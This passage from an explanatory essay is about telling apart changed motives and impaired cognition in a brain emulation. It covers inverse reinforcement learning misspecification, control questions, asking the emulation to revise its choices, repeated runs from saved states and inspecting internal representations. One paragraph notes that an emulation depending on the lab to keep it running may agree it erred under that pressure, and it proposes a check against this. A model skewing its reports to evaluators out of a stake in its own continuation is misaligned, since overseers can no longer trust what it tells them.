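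The last row shows the theorem in practice. The inferred goals were almost worthless without a starting assumption about how good the chooser is. Given such an assumption, learning the chooser's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. The gains were smaller than they look, because the neural network that learned the planner was inexact. For a chooser who planned perfectly, an exact model scored 98% and the learned models about 87%. All the choosers were simulated. Shah and colleagues also call the assumption of the same bias across tasks very strong, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

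Other results suggest that mistaken assumptions often have limited effects on inference. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that inference tolerates many errors in the assumed planner if that planner is a softmax rule, but none if it is perfectly optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that getting the softmax temperature wrong does not change the inferred order of preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) finds that, under certain conditions, small errors in the model of the human cause only small errors in the inferred goals.

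These results are more reassuring for someone building an assistant than for someone checking an emulation. The builder can accept an assistant that values a charity's dollar at 57 cents instead of 60, but the researcher checking an emulation needs to know whether that difference is real, and a small error in the fitted model is enough to produce it.

### Control tasks

Because goals can be assumed known in some tasks, researchers have reason to include control questions. If the emulation has to say which of two sums is larger, the researcher can assume it is trying to be right and attribute any errors to the planner. The question should match the suspected fault. An emulation that reads gifts to charity as 5% smaller than they are will still rank gifts correctly against each other, but if asked whether $6.10 to keep is more or less than $6.30 for the charity, it will read $6.30 as about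 $6 and answer wrongly. Arithmetic questions would show whether it can still combine sums, which the dot judgements described earlier would not.

Correct answers make it more likely that the motives have changed, provided that the emulation handles sums the same way when it chooses as when it is tested. It may not, since Shah and colleagues warn that biases can differ between tasks. Wrong answers show that cognition is impaired, but the motives may have changed too. The researcher could correct the gifts for the measured misreading, refit θ and see whether any shift remained.

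### The wish to revise

The researcher can also ask the emulation whether it stands by its choices. If the researcher points out that a gift it refused was $10.50 and not $10, an emulation that had misread the sum should want to change its answer, and one that cares less about the charity should not. The experiments with budgets found that people who revise their choices do not reliably become more consistent, but here the researcher is checking which way the choices change.

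A wish to revise is useful evidence, but it can mislead because it is also behaviour and depends on how the researcher asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which some people reversed their view of a puzzle about gambles after hearing an argument about the rational answer. An emulation that depends on the laboratory to keep it running may also have reasons to agree that it made a mistake. The researcher could reduce that pressure by also offering corrections on choices where there was no misreading, and counting how often the emulation accepts them.

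### Repeated runs from one saved state

Repeatedly asking the emulation the same question from one saved state separates the noise in a single decision from changes in mood, fatigue and memory over a session.

The original's answers mix all of these together, so comparing them with the restored runs can make a perfect copy look faulty. Suppose the original's θ was $9.50 for half the session and $10.50 for the rest, with λ = 2.5 throughout. Over the whole session, the original would give 12%, 50% and 88% of the time, which fits θ = $10 and λ = 2. A perfect copy repeatedly restored to a moment when θ was $9.50 would show θ = $9.50 and λ = 2.5. The four-model comparison would indicate that both parameters had changed.

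In a fairer test, researchers run the emulation through the original's entire session a thousand times, with the same offers in the same order but fresh simulated noise each time. They fit θ and λ to each run and check whether the original's values fall within the usual range. The comparison is still uneven, because the emulation supplies a thousand sessions and the original only a few. If the original's θ lies in the outer 1% of the runs, either the copy is wrong or the original had an unusual day, and nobody can rerun the original to find out which.

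### Looking inside

A researcher who can restore a saved state can also inspect it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate why this could help with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better than hers. Her call is consistent with either of these opposite goals. Someone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, and whether it led her to call when she expected to win or when she expected to lose.

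In Alice's case the variables have names such as "probability of winning", but a simulated brain has no labels, so a researcher would have to work out which patterns of activity represent the gift, its size and its importance to the chooser. They could start from the different predictions of the two readings in the table. Under impaired cognition, the emulation should already represent the gift as too small before any weighing starts, whereas under altered motives it should represent the size accurately. Comparing this representation with the original brain's would again require recordings from before the scan.
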